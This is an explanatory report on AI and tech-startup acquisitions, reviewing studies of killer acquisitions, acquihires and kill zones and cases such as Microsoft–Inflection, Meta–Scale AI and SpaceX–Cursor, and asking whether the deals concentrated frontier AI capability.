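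Killer acquisitions are hard to identify even in hindsight. Ederer and Tameez accept that a single abandoned drug does not prove that a deal was one, but argue that an unusually high rate of abandonment still reveals the overall effect. Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues (2024) tried to judge individual deals in *Ex-post evaluation*, a study for the European Commission. They began with 6,315 drug deals from 2014 to 2018, including licences and research agreements, and had enough information on about half. Of those, 240 brought together drugs with the same use and mechanism, and in 183 of these deals at least one of the drugs was later dropped.

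That number means little by itself, since most drugs fail anyway. Buccirossi and colleagues set aside cases with an apparent technical or clinical reason, and a few in which the drug turned out to be still in development. This left 89 deals that deserved further scrutiny. Public records were rarely enough to establish whether a drug had been dropped to avoid competition, and the researchers concluded that investigators would need the companies' internal documents. Only 17 of the 89 deals were mergers or acquisitions, or 3.4 a year, far below the 46 to 63 a year in the earlier study. The gap is partly because the European study left out drugs that had not yet reached trials and deals with too little information.

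### How an AI laboratory differs from a drug company

Barnett also doubts that the results apply outside medicine, and Cunningham and colleagues themselves warn that technology companies would be harder to study. These doubts are well founded for AI laboratories.

Outsiders cannot see most of an AI laboratory's projects. No public register lists training runs, and a company can work on a model for months without announcing it. If a company buys an AI startup and cancels the startup's next model, outsiders may never learn that the model existed.

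It is also harder to identify substitutes for AI products. Medicines can be grouped by therapeutic class and mechanism, but a general-purpose model competes to some degree with almost every other AI product. A startup that sells a coding assistant built on a large developer's model is that developer's customer and also competes with the developer's own assistant. Whether the two assistants "overlap" in the study's sense is a matter of judgement.

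One part of the model fits AI well. A laboratory has to keep spending heavily to stay near the frontier, so a buyer can save a great deal of money by stopping the laboratory's work. But the study found the effect where the buyer had few competitors. In late 2026, at least three developers had general-purpose models within 60 days of the best, so none of them could protect a monopoly by closing one more laboratory. The motive should be stronger in narrower markets that a single company dominates.

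Patents are probably the biggest difference between buying a drug company and buying an AI laboratory. A company that buys a drug and shelves it can use the patent to keep others from making it for years, even if all the scientists leave. Much of an AI laboratory's value is in what its researchers know, and they can take that to a competitor or found a new company. A buyer that wants to remove the laboratory as a rival therefore has to keep its researchers, which makes the purchase look just like one made to hire them.

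## What happened when large technology firms bought startups

Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft together bought 362 companies from 2015 to 2023, according to *Tech Giants and Startup Acquisitions* (Bottan and Gautier, 2025). More than half were five years old or younger. The pace slowed from almost five purchases a month in the first three years to fewer than two in the last three, although the 2023 figures may be incomplete.

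Software startups leave far fewer public records than drug projects, so economists have relied on indirect signs, such as whether the startup's product is still on sale, who cites its patents, where its staff now work, and how much investors put into similar companies.

### Whether the products survive

Most of the acquired startups' products disappear. For *Big Tech Acquisitions and Product Discontinuation*, Gautier and Maitry (2024) checked the websites, app-store pages and press coverage of 329 companies that the five firms had bought between 2015 and 2021. Bottan and Gautier repeated the check a year later, after dropping two deals that did not belong on the list.

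| Fate of the startup's product | January 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| On sale under its own name, with its own website | 28% | 19% |
| On sale as part of the buyer's range | 6% | 12% |
| Gone, without an announcement | 45.5% | 48% |
| Gone, after an announcement | 12% | 13% |
| Unknown | 8.5% | 9% |

One of the discontinued products was Shoefitr, which helped online shoppers choose the right shoe size. Amazon bought it in 2015 and later said it no longer used the service. Affeldt and Kesler (2021), in *Competitors' Reactions to Big Tech Acquisitions*, identified 54 mobile apps that the same five firms acquired between 2015 and 2019. The buyers also discontinued half of these, mostly the smaller ones. The surviving apps became free but requested access to more personal data.

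As with medicines, a product's end does not prove that the buyer set out to stop it. Google, for example, used the technology and staff of the startup Moodstocks in its own work on virtual and augmented reality. Gautier and Maitry also count a company as inactive if the buyer wanted only its staff, even when the deal did what both sides intended. Branding also affects the count. Apple, which sells nearly everything under its own name, had dropped the products of 49 of the 60 companies it bought.

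Many of these products would probably have failed anyway. The youngest companies and those with the fewest completed funding rounds were the most likely to disappear, whereas a buyer worried about competition would presumably have been more interested in the advanced ones. Neither study followed similar startups that stayed independent, so there is no normal failure rate to compare with. The closest available comparison is Eisfeld's research on software companies, which Gautier and Maitry summarise. Across all buyers, 57 per cent of acquired products were discontinued under their original name, compared with 80 per cent when the buyer was one of the five. The higher rate could be a sign of suppression, or companies with many products may find it easier to absorb another.

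Gautier and Maitry also found that buyers were more likely to announce a closure when the startup worked in the area that brought in most of the buyer's own revenue. No other factor they tested made a clear difference. This pattern is suspicious, but they had only 40 such closures to study, and a company that owns two similar products will often keep just one. In 2020, Apple bought Fleetsmith, which made software for managing fleets of Apple devices. Two years later it closed the service and suggested its own Apple Business Essentials as one alternative.

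To find the deals most likely to be killer acquisitions, Bottan and Gautier looked for products that closed soon after the purchase and whose buyer had a similar product of its own. They had enough information on 36 of the 40 closures. Fifteen products closed in the same calendar year as the purchase, and in six of these cases the buyer had its own version. Another six closed the following year, and in three of these cases the buyer had its own version. That makes nine possible killer acquisitions among 327 deals, or just under 3 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of drug acquisitions were killer acquisitions.

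The true number in technology could be higher or lower than nine. It could be lower because a buyer that only wanted the staff would also be likely to close the company quickly. It could be higher because the method covers only announced closures, and a buyer that wanted to eliminate a rival would have little reason to announce it. Another 156 companies disappeared without an announcement.

### Whether innovation falls

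Even if a product disappears, other engineers may still use the technology behind it. Patent citations give a rough measure of this, because a new patent has to cite the earlier ones it builds on. *Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions* (Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe, 2025) covers 1,190 startup purchases by the same five firms and the hardware makers Cisco, Intel and Qualcomm. It compares citations to the startups' patents, before and after the purchase, with citations to other patents in the same technical field.

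After a purchase, the startup's patents received about 1.1 more citations a year, a large increase given that the average patent in the sample received 0.8. Three-quarters of the extra citations came from companies other than the buyer. When Ederer and colleagues grouped all the patents on one invention, the gain was smaller but still clear, at 0.43 a year.

Whether the purchases caused the increase is less certain, because buyers may have chosen technologies that were already becoming popular. Dating each citation by the year the citing company applied for its patent shows citations rising for five years before the purchase. Dating it by the year that patent was granted shows no such rise in the last three years before the purchase. Ederer and colleagues prefer the grant date, because applicants and examiners can add citations while an application is pending, but they accept that a sceptic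 might disagree.

In their results for whole technical fields, the purchases seem to follow innovation more than they cause it. Patenting in a field was usually growing before one of the eight firms first bought a startup there. Compared with fields that had grown equally fast, patenting rose further only where the firms went on to buy more startups, and it did not increase after the last purchase. The more startups the eight firms had bought in a field, the larger their combined share of its patents. Some of those patents came from the startups and others were the buyers' own.

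De Barsy and Gautier (2024), in *Big Tech Acquisitions and Innovation*, studied whether the buyer keeps developing the technology it buys. Among 859 purchases by the big five between 1996 and 2021, they found 252 startups with patents. They analysed 541 patents that they could follow from nine months before the purchase to three years after. Buyers cited these patents more at first, but the effect was gone after a year and a half. The later decline came mainly from the buyer's core fields, which they defined as those where it held at least 1 per cent of the year's patents.

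Other companies kept building on the technology for up to two and a half years after the purchase, which suggests that it had not simply matured. De Barsy and Gautier suspect that buyers shelved some technologies that threatened their own research. Their finding is the best evidence of suppression in the patent studies, although it is indirect. One per cent is a low threshold for calling a field core, and a company might stop building on a patent because the engineers who understood it have left. The finding is compatible with that of Ederer and colleagues, since most of the extra citations they found came from outsiders.

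A study for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, is less favourable to acquisitions. In *Acquisitions and their effect on start-up innovation*, Berger, Calligaris and colleagues (2025) used company data from 60 countries for 2001 to 2021 and included buyers of all kinds, not only technology giants. They found that startups patented less after being bought and that the buyers did not patent correspondingly more. This leads them to worry that some of the deals serve to restrict competition.

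Patenting can fall while citations rise, because Berger and colleagues count new inventions and Ederer and colleagues measure the influence of old ones. A startup's earlier work can spread even if its team produces nothing more. A fall in patenting also need not be deliberate. *Slack Acquisitions*, an article on Columbia Law School's blog, describes deals, including Microsoft's purchase of Danger and Google's purchase of Bump, in which a startup's idea fades because the buyer's incentives, procedures or priorities don't suit it. Customers who would have used the finished product lose as much as if the buyer had stopped it on purpose.

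About two-thirds of the startups in the eight-firm study had no patents, so the citation results don't apply to them. The share with at least one patent ranged from 17 per cent of Facebook's purchases to 70 per cent of Qualcomm's. An AI laboratory whose main assets are code, trained parameters and unpublished know-how has more in common with the startups Facebook bought than with those Qualcomm bought. Its methods could spread widely, or disappear, without affecting patent citations.

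### How many of the staff leave

When a startup's main asset is know-how, whether its staff stay matters most. Ederer and colleagues traced the employees of 606 of the startups through public résumés, mostly from LinkedIn. Almost 40 per cent left within a year of the purchase, more than half within three years, and about two-thirds within five.

Some of the startups' employees would have changed jobs anyway, so the researchers compared each one with someone at the buyer who had started there in the same year that the employee joined the startup.

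| Buyer | Startups bought | Startups with a patent | Startup staff still at the buyer after three years | Gap to the buyer's own staff, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 260 | 24% | 45% | 38 |
| Microsoft | 236 | 31% | 44% | 23 |
| Cisco | 222 | 35% | 50% | 5 |
| Apple | 126 | 36% | 56% | 19 |
| Amazon | 103 | 23% | 50% | 23 |
| Facebook | 102 | 17% | 46% | 44 |
| Intel | 97 | 57% | 47% | 16 |
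| Qualcomm | 44 | 70% | 54% | 27 |

All eight buyers lost roughly half of the startups' staff. This was far more unusual at Facebook and Google, where most other employees stayed, than at Cisco.

The departures may have helped the technology to spread. Where a buyer kept the average share of staff, about 45 per cent, the startup's patents gained 0.91 citations a year. Where it kept about 85 per cent, the highest share in the sample, the gain was about 0.3 lower. Ederer and colleagues suggest that people who leave take their knowledge to other companies or found new ones. The evidence is fairly weak, because the link between staff retention and citations is only marginally significant in the stricter of their two tests. Startups that kept more of their staff also already had more-cited patents.

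If AI laboratories lose staff at a similar rate, a buyer will start losing the advantage it gained within a year of the purchase, some of it to competitors. But the averages include salespeople and office managers, while a laboratory's ability to train a frontier model may depend on a few dozen people. A buyer can offer those people shares that they forfeit if they leave early.

### How a kill zone could arise

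Acquisitions can also affect startups that nobody buys. Some people say that the presence of a rich buyer discourages venture capitalists from funding young companies, even though these investors usually hope to sell their shares at a profit and a rich buyer should make that easier. *Kill Zone* (Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, 2021) quotes the investor Albert Wenger as saying, "The Kill Zone is a real thing."

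Kamepalli and colleagues explain this with a model of digital platforms, which become more valuable as more people use them and are costly to switch between. Suppose a startup launches a phone operating system better than the dominant one. App designers would each have to spend $10,000 to adapt their apps, and would then earn an extra $4,000 a year. If they expect the startup to stay independent for five years, they would earn $20,000, so adapting is worthwhile. If they expect the dominant company to buy it within a year and build the best features into its own system, they would earn only $4,000, so they wait.

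With few apps, the new system attracts one million users instead of ten million. If each user is worth $10, the startup is worth $10 million on its own instead of $100 million. This also lowers the price it can get from the dominant company, because its only alternative to selling is to carry on alone. If building the system costs $30 million, investors who foresee this will probably not fund it, even though the technology is better.

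The argument depends on early users having to make a significant commitment, so it is weaker for products that customers can try and drop easily. A company that uses an AI model to summarise documents can often switch suppliers with little work, so it has less reason to wait and see who buys whom. A kill zone could still arise if investors expect the dominant firm to copy the startup's product or undercut its price.

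### Whether entry and funding fall

The first evidence came from nine apps that Google or Facebook bought. In the three years after each purchase, venture investment in similar startups fell by more than 40 per cent on average, according to a summary from Chicago Booth, where Rajan and Zingales teach. It rose by more than 40 per cent after purchases by other companies. But nine purchases is a small sample, and Google and Facebook may have bought these companies when interest in their fields was already close to its peak.

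Koski, Kässi and Braesemann tested the idea on much more data in *Killers on the road of emerging start-ups*. They divided the startups in the Crunchbase database into 742 product markets. They then compared how markets changed after the first purchase there by one of the big five or IBM, between 2003 and 2021, with changes in markets where none of the six had bought anything. Relative to these other markets, the rate at which new companies entered fell by more than 20 per cent over five years in both the United States and the European Union. Venture funding fell by 56 per cent in the European Union and apparently by about two-thirds in the United States, where the published figure of 678 per cent must be a misprint.

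In the United States, these declines began from a high level because the six firms had bought into markets that were attracting more new companies and more funding than the comparison markets. Entry then fell to about the same level as in the comparison markets, and funding did not fall clearly below theirs until the fifth year. Popular markets often cool down on their own, so Koski and colleagues tried to allow for this by matching markets in the same industry where the number of companies had been growing at similar rates. In one of their American samples, however, the lead in funding seems to have been shrinking before the first purchase.

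They also point out that a drop in funding does not necessarily mean investors fear the buyer. Suppose investors back five startups that make similar photo software, hoping to sell one of them to Google. Once Google buys the best, the other four have lost their most likely buyer, and nobody funds a sixth. The data look the same as in a kill zone, but a ban on such purchases would bring investors back only if they had feared the buyer. If they had hoped to sell to it, a ban would drive them away earlier. *The Effects of Startup Acquisitions on Innovation and Economic Growth*, which fits an economic model to American data, implies that a ban would reduce the number of new startups but lead established companies to innovate more.

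Rival developers' behaviour is further evidence that purchases can discourage competition. Affeldt and Kesler tracked the apps that Google's store listed as similar to each acquired app, in 47 small markets. After a purchase, rival apps were 2.8 percentage points less likely to be updated in a given quarter. Their developers worked more on their other apps instead, and fewer new apps appeared in the affected markets. The study compared these rivals with rivals of apps that the five firms acquired later, so both groups competed with products that a technology giant wanted to buy. This makes it less likely that the result only reflects which markets the buyers chose.

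By contrast, Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2022), in *How Do Top Acquirers Compare in Technology Mergers?*, found that other companies did not slow their buying in a business category after one of the big five made its first purchase there. They sorted technology deals from 2010 to 2020 into about 170 categories. On average, the categories that the big five entered gained about six more new acquirers than comparable ones, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 10. Jin, Leccese and Wagman argue that other companies that buy into a category can then compete with the big five there.

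But a count of acquirers is a poor measure of how many startups exist. If ten companies each buy a different startup, the category gains ten acquirers and may lose ten independent companies. Jin and colleagues present the result only as a correlation. They also disclose that Jin had worked at Amazon, consulted for firms in the study and owned shares in one of them.

Prado and Bauer (2022) found that the number of venture capital deals and the amount invested both rose in an industry after one of the big five bought a startup there. According to de Barsy and Gautier, the increase faded after several quarters. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the fall that Koski and colleagues found over five years. A purchase could attract investors who hope to sell the next startup but leave when no second buyer appears.

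The result also depends on how broad the market is. In a broad industry, developers who abandon one kind of product may start another in the same category, so total entry hardly changes. In a market of a few dozen similar apps, the same move counts as lost entry. The choice of comparison matters too, because markets where no large firm has bought anything tend to be less active to begin with, and purchases by other companies may differ in size and timing. Results also vary by period. Gugler, Szücs and Wohak found that purchases by the big five reduced venture funding, but that their effect on patenting was negative before 2010 and positive afterwards. The evidence for a kill zone is therefore stronger in narrow markets and over several years than for whole industries.

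### Why none of these studies measures frontier capability

The studies describe buyers that enter growing fields early, drop most of the products they acquire, and lose about half of the acquired employees within three years. There is little proof that they usually buy startups to stop a rival. It is also unclear how much the purchases improve their ability to build new technology, because the studies measure products on sale, patents, jobs and funding.

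Gautier and Maitry classed almost 30 per cent of the 329 acquisitions they studied as AI and data analytics, a category in which the typical startup was only four years old. They worry that these purchases leave smaller competitors with less access to the technology. But the category ranges from speech recognition to business analytics. Apple, for example, bought the voice startup Voysis to improve its assistant, Siri. Such a purchase can make a product better without changing who can train a frontier model.

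Averages over hundreds of deals would also hide an effect that depends on a few of them. In the eight-firm study, Google's purchase of the AI laboratory DeepMind is one of 1,190 deals. If that purchase did more to concentrate AI capability than all the others combined, the average would barely show it. To measure the purchase's effect, a researcher would need to know how close DeepMind was to the best systems of its time and how far both companies would have got separately.

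The samples also leave out some of the deals that matter most for AI. De Barsy and Gautier exclude licences and investments short of a takeover, and Bottan and Gautier removed Amazon's deal with Angel.ai because Amazon had hired only one person. A company that hires a laboratory's leading researchers and licenses its models without buying the laboratory would not count as an acquirer in either study.

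## How AI startups are bought, and what the buyers gained

A large company can take over what matters most in an AI startup without buying the startup itself. Several of the best-known deals since 2024 worked this way. AI deals take four main forms:

| Form | Shares | Staff | Technology | What remains of the startup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full purchase | Buyer gets all of them | Most join the buyer | Buyer owns it | A subsidiary or product line |
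| Acquihire | Buyer gets all of them | The reason for the deal | Buyer owns it but may not use it | Usually nothing |
| Reverse acquihire | Buyer gets few or none | Founders and leading engineers join the buyer | Buyer gets a licence | An independent company without its key people |
| Minority stake with a cloud contract | Investor gets some | Stay where they are | Investor may get rights to use or resell it | An independent developer that rents computing power from its investor |

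The reverse acquihire has several other names, including "quasi-merger" and "pracquisition". In *The Rise of the Pracquisition*, Hutchinson (2026) attributes its popularity largely to speed. A company that buys a large American startup must notify the authorities and wait before closing the deal. If it only hires the staff and licenses the technology, it can usually start at once.

The form of the deal also affects who gets the money. Suppose a buyer is willing to spend $1 billion on a startup, and investors own 60 per cent of the shares. In a full purchase or an acquihire, the investors get $600 million. In a reverse acquihire, the buyer might spend $600 million on pay for the people it hires and $400 million on the licence. If the startup passes the licence fee on to its shareholders, the investors get $240 million.

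A buyer that mainly wants the staff still pays for a licence because investors might otherwise sue the founders for abandoning the company. Hutchinson sees the fee as a way to buy off such claims. Investors who joined late do worst because they paid the highest price for their shares.

### Microsoft and Inflection

Inflection's founders included Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, who had both worked at DeepMind. From 2022 they built a chatbot called Pi and the models behind it, and raised more than $1 billion. On 7 March 2024 Inflection released a new model, Inflection-2.5, which it compared with the best models from OpenAI and Google. Twelve days later the company announced a deal with Microsoft.

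Suleyman, Simonyan and almost all of Inflection's other employees moved to Microsoft, where they formed a new unit in charge of the Copilot assistant, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser. Microsoft paid $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models and another $30 million for Inflection to waive its legal claims over the mass hiring.

Inflection's investors reportedly got back 1.1 to 1.5 times what they had put in. For the investments Hutchinson lists, this comes to almost $1.8 billion, nearly three times what Microsoft paid. The reported returns presumably include money Inflection had not yet spent, or the value of the shares investors kept.

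Inflection was left with a new chief executive, its old model and very few of the people who had built it. It turned to business customers and offered Inflection-2.5 through Microsoft's cloud. It could still license the model elsewhere. In *Mergers & Cooptive Acquisitions*, a working paper from the American Antitrust Institute, Kazimirov (2025) argues that this right was worth little once the engineers who could improve the model had gone. In November 2024 the new chief executive, Sean White, told TechCrunch that Inflection would no longer compete to build the next generation of models.

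### Adept, Character.AI, Windsurf and Groq

Adept was developing models that could operate software for office workers. In June 2024 Amazon hired its co-founders and about two-thirds of its staff, and took a non-exclusive licence. Adept's investors recovered roughly the $414 million they had invested. Amazon gave the team a new laboratory in San Francisco and set it to work on the company's Nova models.

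Character.AI let users talk to chatbots with invented personalities. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left Google after the company declined to release a chatbot they had built there. In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back both founders and brought in about 30 of the startup's roughly 130 employees. Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Gemini, Google's main family of models. Google also got a licence, but people working on AI at the company told the *Wall Street Journal* that they didn't know what it would do with the licence.

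Character.AI kept its product and users, and replaced its own models with open ones such as Meta's Llama. In October 2026 it announced that it was bankrupt, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. A buyer then paid just over $32 million for the platform at auction, about 1 per cent of what Google had paid two years earlier. Lawsuits over the deaths of young users had also damaged the business, so the loss of its researchers explains only part of its decline.

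Windsurf, which made a coding assistant, was split between Google and another startup, Cognition. OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, but the deal lapsed in July 2025. Google then hired its chief executive, Varun Mohan, and a few dozen colleagues, and paid $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence. Within days Cognition bought the rest of the company, including the product, the brand and most of the staff. Google released its own coding tool, Antigravity, that November.

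Groq designs chips for running AI models. In December 2025 Nvidia, the dominant seller of AI chips, hired Groq's founder and other leaders and licensed its technology for a reported $20 billion. Kazimirov considers this deal more worrying than the earlier ones. Groq competed directly with Nvidia, expected revenue of $500 million and reportedly had no plans to sell. Nvidia also paid almost three times Groq's $7 billion valuation from a few months earlier.

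Of these deals, Nvidia's comes closest to meeting the conditions for a killer acquisition, since a dominant company hired the leaders of Groq, a direct rival. But Nvidia announced a chip based on Groq's technology in March 2026, so it evidently wanted to use the technology. The deal may concentrate the supply of chips, but it did not remove a developer of frontier models.

### Whether the startups could have carried on

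Kazimirov compares Inflection, Adept and Character.AI before and after their deals. All three had been building their own large models, but they stopped competing in that area and turned to applications.

| Startup | Money raised | Staff who moved | Before the deal | After the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Over $1 billion | Almost all | Own models, in public use | Old model, sold to businesses |
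| Adept | Over $400 million | About two-thirds | Own models, no public product | Software agents, with outdated models |
| Character.AI | $193 million | About a quarter | Own models, in public use | Chatbots running on open models |

The startups might have withdrawn even without the deals, so the deals may not have reduced the number of future frontier developers. Korinek and Vipra's figures suggest that the computing power for a leading training run would have cost about $390 million in 2024 and almost $1.2 billion in 2025. Character.AI had never raised enough for the 2024 run. Adept had raised barely enough and had already spent part of it. Inflection could perhaps have paid for one more generation of models.

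More investment could have kept these startups going, and the sale prices give some indication of how likely they were to get it. Adept's investors accepted roughly their money back, which suggests they had no better offer. Inflection's did only slightly better. Character.AI's received about 2.5 times the value of their shares in the previous funding round, and the company had a large and loyal audience. It could probably have survived as a business, though perhaps not as a developer of frontier models, which both companies in the deal said had become too expensive for it.

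Some young developers had a chance of competing independently. Moonshot, founded in 2023, was only about three months behind the frontier in December 2026, although American agencies accuse it of relying heavily on distillation. Inflection is the most plausible case of a contender lost to a deal, because it had money, a recent model and an experienced team. But a startup whose founders want to leave has a poor chance of catching up, whether Microsoft or another company hires them.

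Kazimirov looks for evidence of the buyers' intentions in the licences, the prices and what happened to the products, and finds it ambiguous. He ranks Google's deal as the most likely to have harmed competition, followed by Microsoft's and then Amazon's, because Google already had competing models and paid a modest premium. But price is weak evidence of intent, as it is in the drug industry. More than a dozen other laboratories were also catching up with GPT-4 in 2024, so removing one competitor would have done little to protect Google.

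### Meta and Scale AI

Scale AI supplied paid expert work to developers including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Meta. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of the company. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta with several colleagues to lead its new superintelligence laboratory. The deal combined a minority stake with the kind of hiring found in a reverse acquihire. Hutchinson considers this better for investors than a licensing deal, because the buyer shares their interest in the startup's success.

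Meta's rivals had good reason to worry about continuing to send work to Scale. A developer that orders 5,000 difficult chemistry problems reveals that its model is weak at chemistry. Its instructions to the people who write the solutions also show what it considers a good answer. Scale promised to keep such information confidential, but Meta now owned almost half of the company.

Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, roughly a sixth of Scale's revenue. Reuters also reported that Microsoft and xAI were pulling back. OpenAI confirmed that it was ending its work with Scale, but it had started months earlier because it wanted more specialised experts. In July Scale laid off about 200 people, 14 per cent of its staff.

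The customers leaving Scale turned to their own teams and to other vendors. The alternatives included Mercor, Turing, Labelbox, Handshake and Surge AI, which already had more revenue than Scale. Handshake's chief executive told Reuters that demand had tripled overnight, and Labelbox's chief executive expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by the end of the year. Both were promoting their companies, but their claims are consistent with what the customers did.

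Meta's purchase would have failed as a way to deny data to rivals. Scale's contractors were free to work for other vendors, and many similar experts were available elsewhere. The data Scale had produced for Google belonged to Google, so Meta could not simply take it over. That August, TechCrunch reported that researchers in Meta's laboratory were also using Surge and Mercor.

Meta's main gain was probably Wang and his colleagues, along with what they knew about how the leading laboratories collect data. That knowledge can be valuable even if the contracts disappear. But the deal also strengthened the independent vendors that supplied Meta's competitors.

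### SpaceX and Cursor

Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX absorbed xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. In April it signed an agreement with Anysphere, a startup whose Cursor program helps developers write code. SpaceX agreed to supply Anysphere with computing power and train models with it, and received an option to buy the startup for $60 billion.

If SpaceX chose not to buy Cursor, it would owe the company $10 billion, including a $1.5 billion termination fee and an $8.5 billion deferred service fee. Completing the $60 billion purchase therefore cost $50 billion more than declining it. Cursor had alternatives, since it had been in talks to raise $2 billion at a valuation of more than $50 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026). PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) puts the price at 30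 times Cursor's annualized revenue.

SpaceX sold shares to the public in June and exercised its option to buy Cursor days later. It closed the purchase on 14 August, paying entirely in its own shares (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*).

In its June prospectus, SpaceX told investors that programmers who use an AI assistant generate "context-rich, verifiable data", including their requests, revisions and decisions about how to structure a program. SpaceX expected access to this data to improve Grok. A prospectus is partly a sales document, but it is better evidence than a launch announcement because companies can face lawsuits over misleading statements in it.

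Suppose a programmer asks for code to sort customer records, rejects the first attempt, corrects two lines of the second and then runs the project's tests without an error. The record of this session contains a realistic task, a failed attempt, a correction and evidence that the final version works. An AI developer can use it as a worked example, or turn the task and its tests into a practice environment for reinforcement learning.

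The first joint model, Grok 4.5, came out on 8 July. Cursor called it "our most powerful model yet", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). *Model Drop* (2026), in the newsletter Handy AI, says the partners trained it on trillions of tokens of real developer data.

SpaceX released Grok 4.5 five weeks before it owned Cursor, so a contract was enough to give it Cursor's data. Ownership made the access permanent and let SpaceX deny it to others. It also brought Cursor's staff and a product through which SpaceX could sell its models.

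Musk called the new model "Opus-class", meaning comparable to Anthropic's Claude Opus, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026) put it on a par with Claude Opus 4.8. In the launch results that the developer site Agentpedia reviewed, Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 led on most coding tests, and Opus 4.8 beat Grok 4.5 on a couple of them. Grok's advantage was cost. On one set of programming tasks, it used about a quarter as many output tokens as Opus 4.8.

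This was a real improvement for a company whose models had lagged, especially at coding. *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (Dina, 2026) reports that Musk credited Cursor's data with improving Grok. But the partnership combined the data with Cursor's engineers and SpaceX's chips, and nobody has published a comparison with a version of Grok trained without the data.

Cursor's earlier work hints at what it contributed. Before the takeover, it built a coding model, Composer 2.5, on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Cursor reported scores comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, according to AI Insight Log's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*. Although self-reported, these results suggest that coding data and skilled post-training can greatly improve another company's model. Handy AI thought in July that the Composer line was probably finished.

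Cursor, like the startups of 2024, seems to have given up its separate line of models. Unlike them, it could have carried on, since it had about $2 billion in annual revenue and investors ready to put in more money. It was strong in post-training but had relied on another company's pretrained model, so it could not yet build a frontier model alone.

Whether the data remain valuable depends on whether Cursor keeps its users. According to the Associated Press (2026), many of them chose it partly because it offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also sell competing coding tools. Suppliers that are also competitors can withdraw their models. When OpenAI was preparing to buy Windsurf in 2025, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. DevOps.com reports that by December 2026 SpaceX had renamed Cursor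 "Grok Build", a name that ties the product more closely to a single family of models.

### Which buyers reached the frontier

Most of the buyers were trying to catch up, and most of them were still behind in late 2026.

| Buyer | Deal | Position at the time | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Character.AI, Windsurf | Close behind the leader | Among the top three developers |
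| Microsoft | Inflection | Relied on OpenAI's models | Own models outside the top six |
| Amazon | Adept | Sold Anthropic's models and weaker ones of its own | Best open-weight model about six months behind |
| Meta | Scale AI | Losing ground | Best model 15 points behind Anthropic's |
| SpaceX | Cursor | Behind, especially at coding | Behind, by Musk's own account |

Google is the only buyer here that was clearly at the frontier. Shazeer's return may have helped, since he co-invented the design behind modern language models. But Google already had DeepMind, its own chips and thousands of AI staff, so it would probably have been among the leaders without him. No public evidence shows how many months he saved.

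Kazimirov suggests judging such deals partly by the models buyers release afterwards, and mentions Microsoft's Phi-4 and Amazon's Nova. Phi-4 is poor evidence that Microsoft gained from the Inflection deal, because another part of Microsoft had been releasing Phi models since 2023. Nova is a better example, since Adept's former staff worked on it. He treats Nova as Amazon's entry into the market, although Amazon had already sold its own Titan models. Two years later, the hires had not brought either company to the top of the rankings.

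Muse Wonder, the strongest of the Muse models from Meta's new laboratory, scored slightly below Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026. Kimi was about two months behind the frontier at the time, so Muse Wonder was probably further behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 had been 71 days behind at its release in July 2024. Meta spent $14.3 billion in the intervening two years but was apparently no closer to the frontier, though it might have fallen further behind without Wang's team.

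On 10 November 2026 Musk said that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, the *International Business Times UK* reported. He predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. Even if he is right, SpaceX may not take the lead, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Opus 5.5 by 17 November. SpaceX had said in June that it was already training Grok 5. Three months is also a short time to judge the purchase of Cursor, since the buyer may not have finished training a large model that makes full use of the data.

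Purchases by leaders and by followers affect capability concentration differently. Suppose three developers are within 60 days of the best model and a fourth is 90 days behind. If one of the three buys another, the number within 60 days falls to two. If the fourth instead buys a startup with useful data and cuts its lag to 50 days, the number rises to four. A catch-up purchase can therefore make the frontier less concentrated, even though it gives a rich company control of more of the industry.

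An acquisition can still cause harm if the startup would have become a contender, or if it supplied something that other developers cannot replace. Inflection is a possible example of a lost contender. Scale was an important supplier, but its customers replaced it quickly.

The current leaders have mostly bought tools and products. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to pay about $6.5 billion for io, the hardware startup of the former Apple designer Jony Ive, and $1.1 billion for Statsig, which helps companies test new features. Anthropic bought Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs that its coding assistant already used, and hired the team behind Humanloop, which made software for evaluating models. None of these companies was building a frontier model, and OpenAI and Anthropic evidently did not reach the frontier by buying rival laboratories. OpenAI's purchase of Neptune in December 2025 had more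 effect on other developers. Neptune, which made software for monitoring training runs, announced that it would close its service to outside customers. Those customers had to find a replacement, but several were available.

### Minority stakes and cloud contracts

OpenAI and Anthropic did depend on large cloud companies for money and chips, because both needed far more computing power than they could afford. In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff had used the agency's power to demand confidential documents, so they could examine terms outsiders had never seen.

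The contracts gave the cloud companies shares in the developers or rights to part of the developers' revenue, and in some cases a say in important decisions or a degree of exclusivity. The FTC staff identified ways the contracts could affect competition, but did not conclude that the contracts broke the law. Three of the possible effects bear directly on who can build frontier models.

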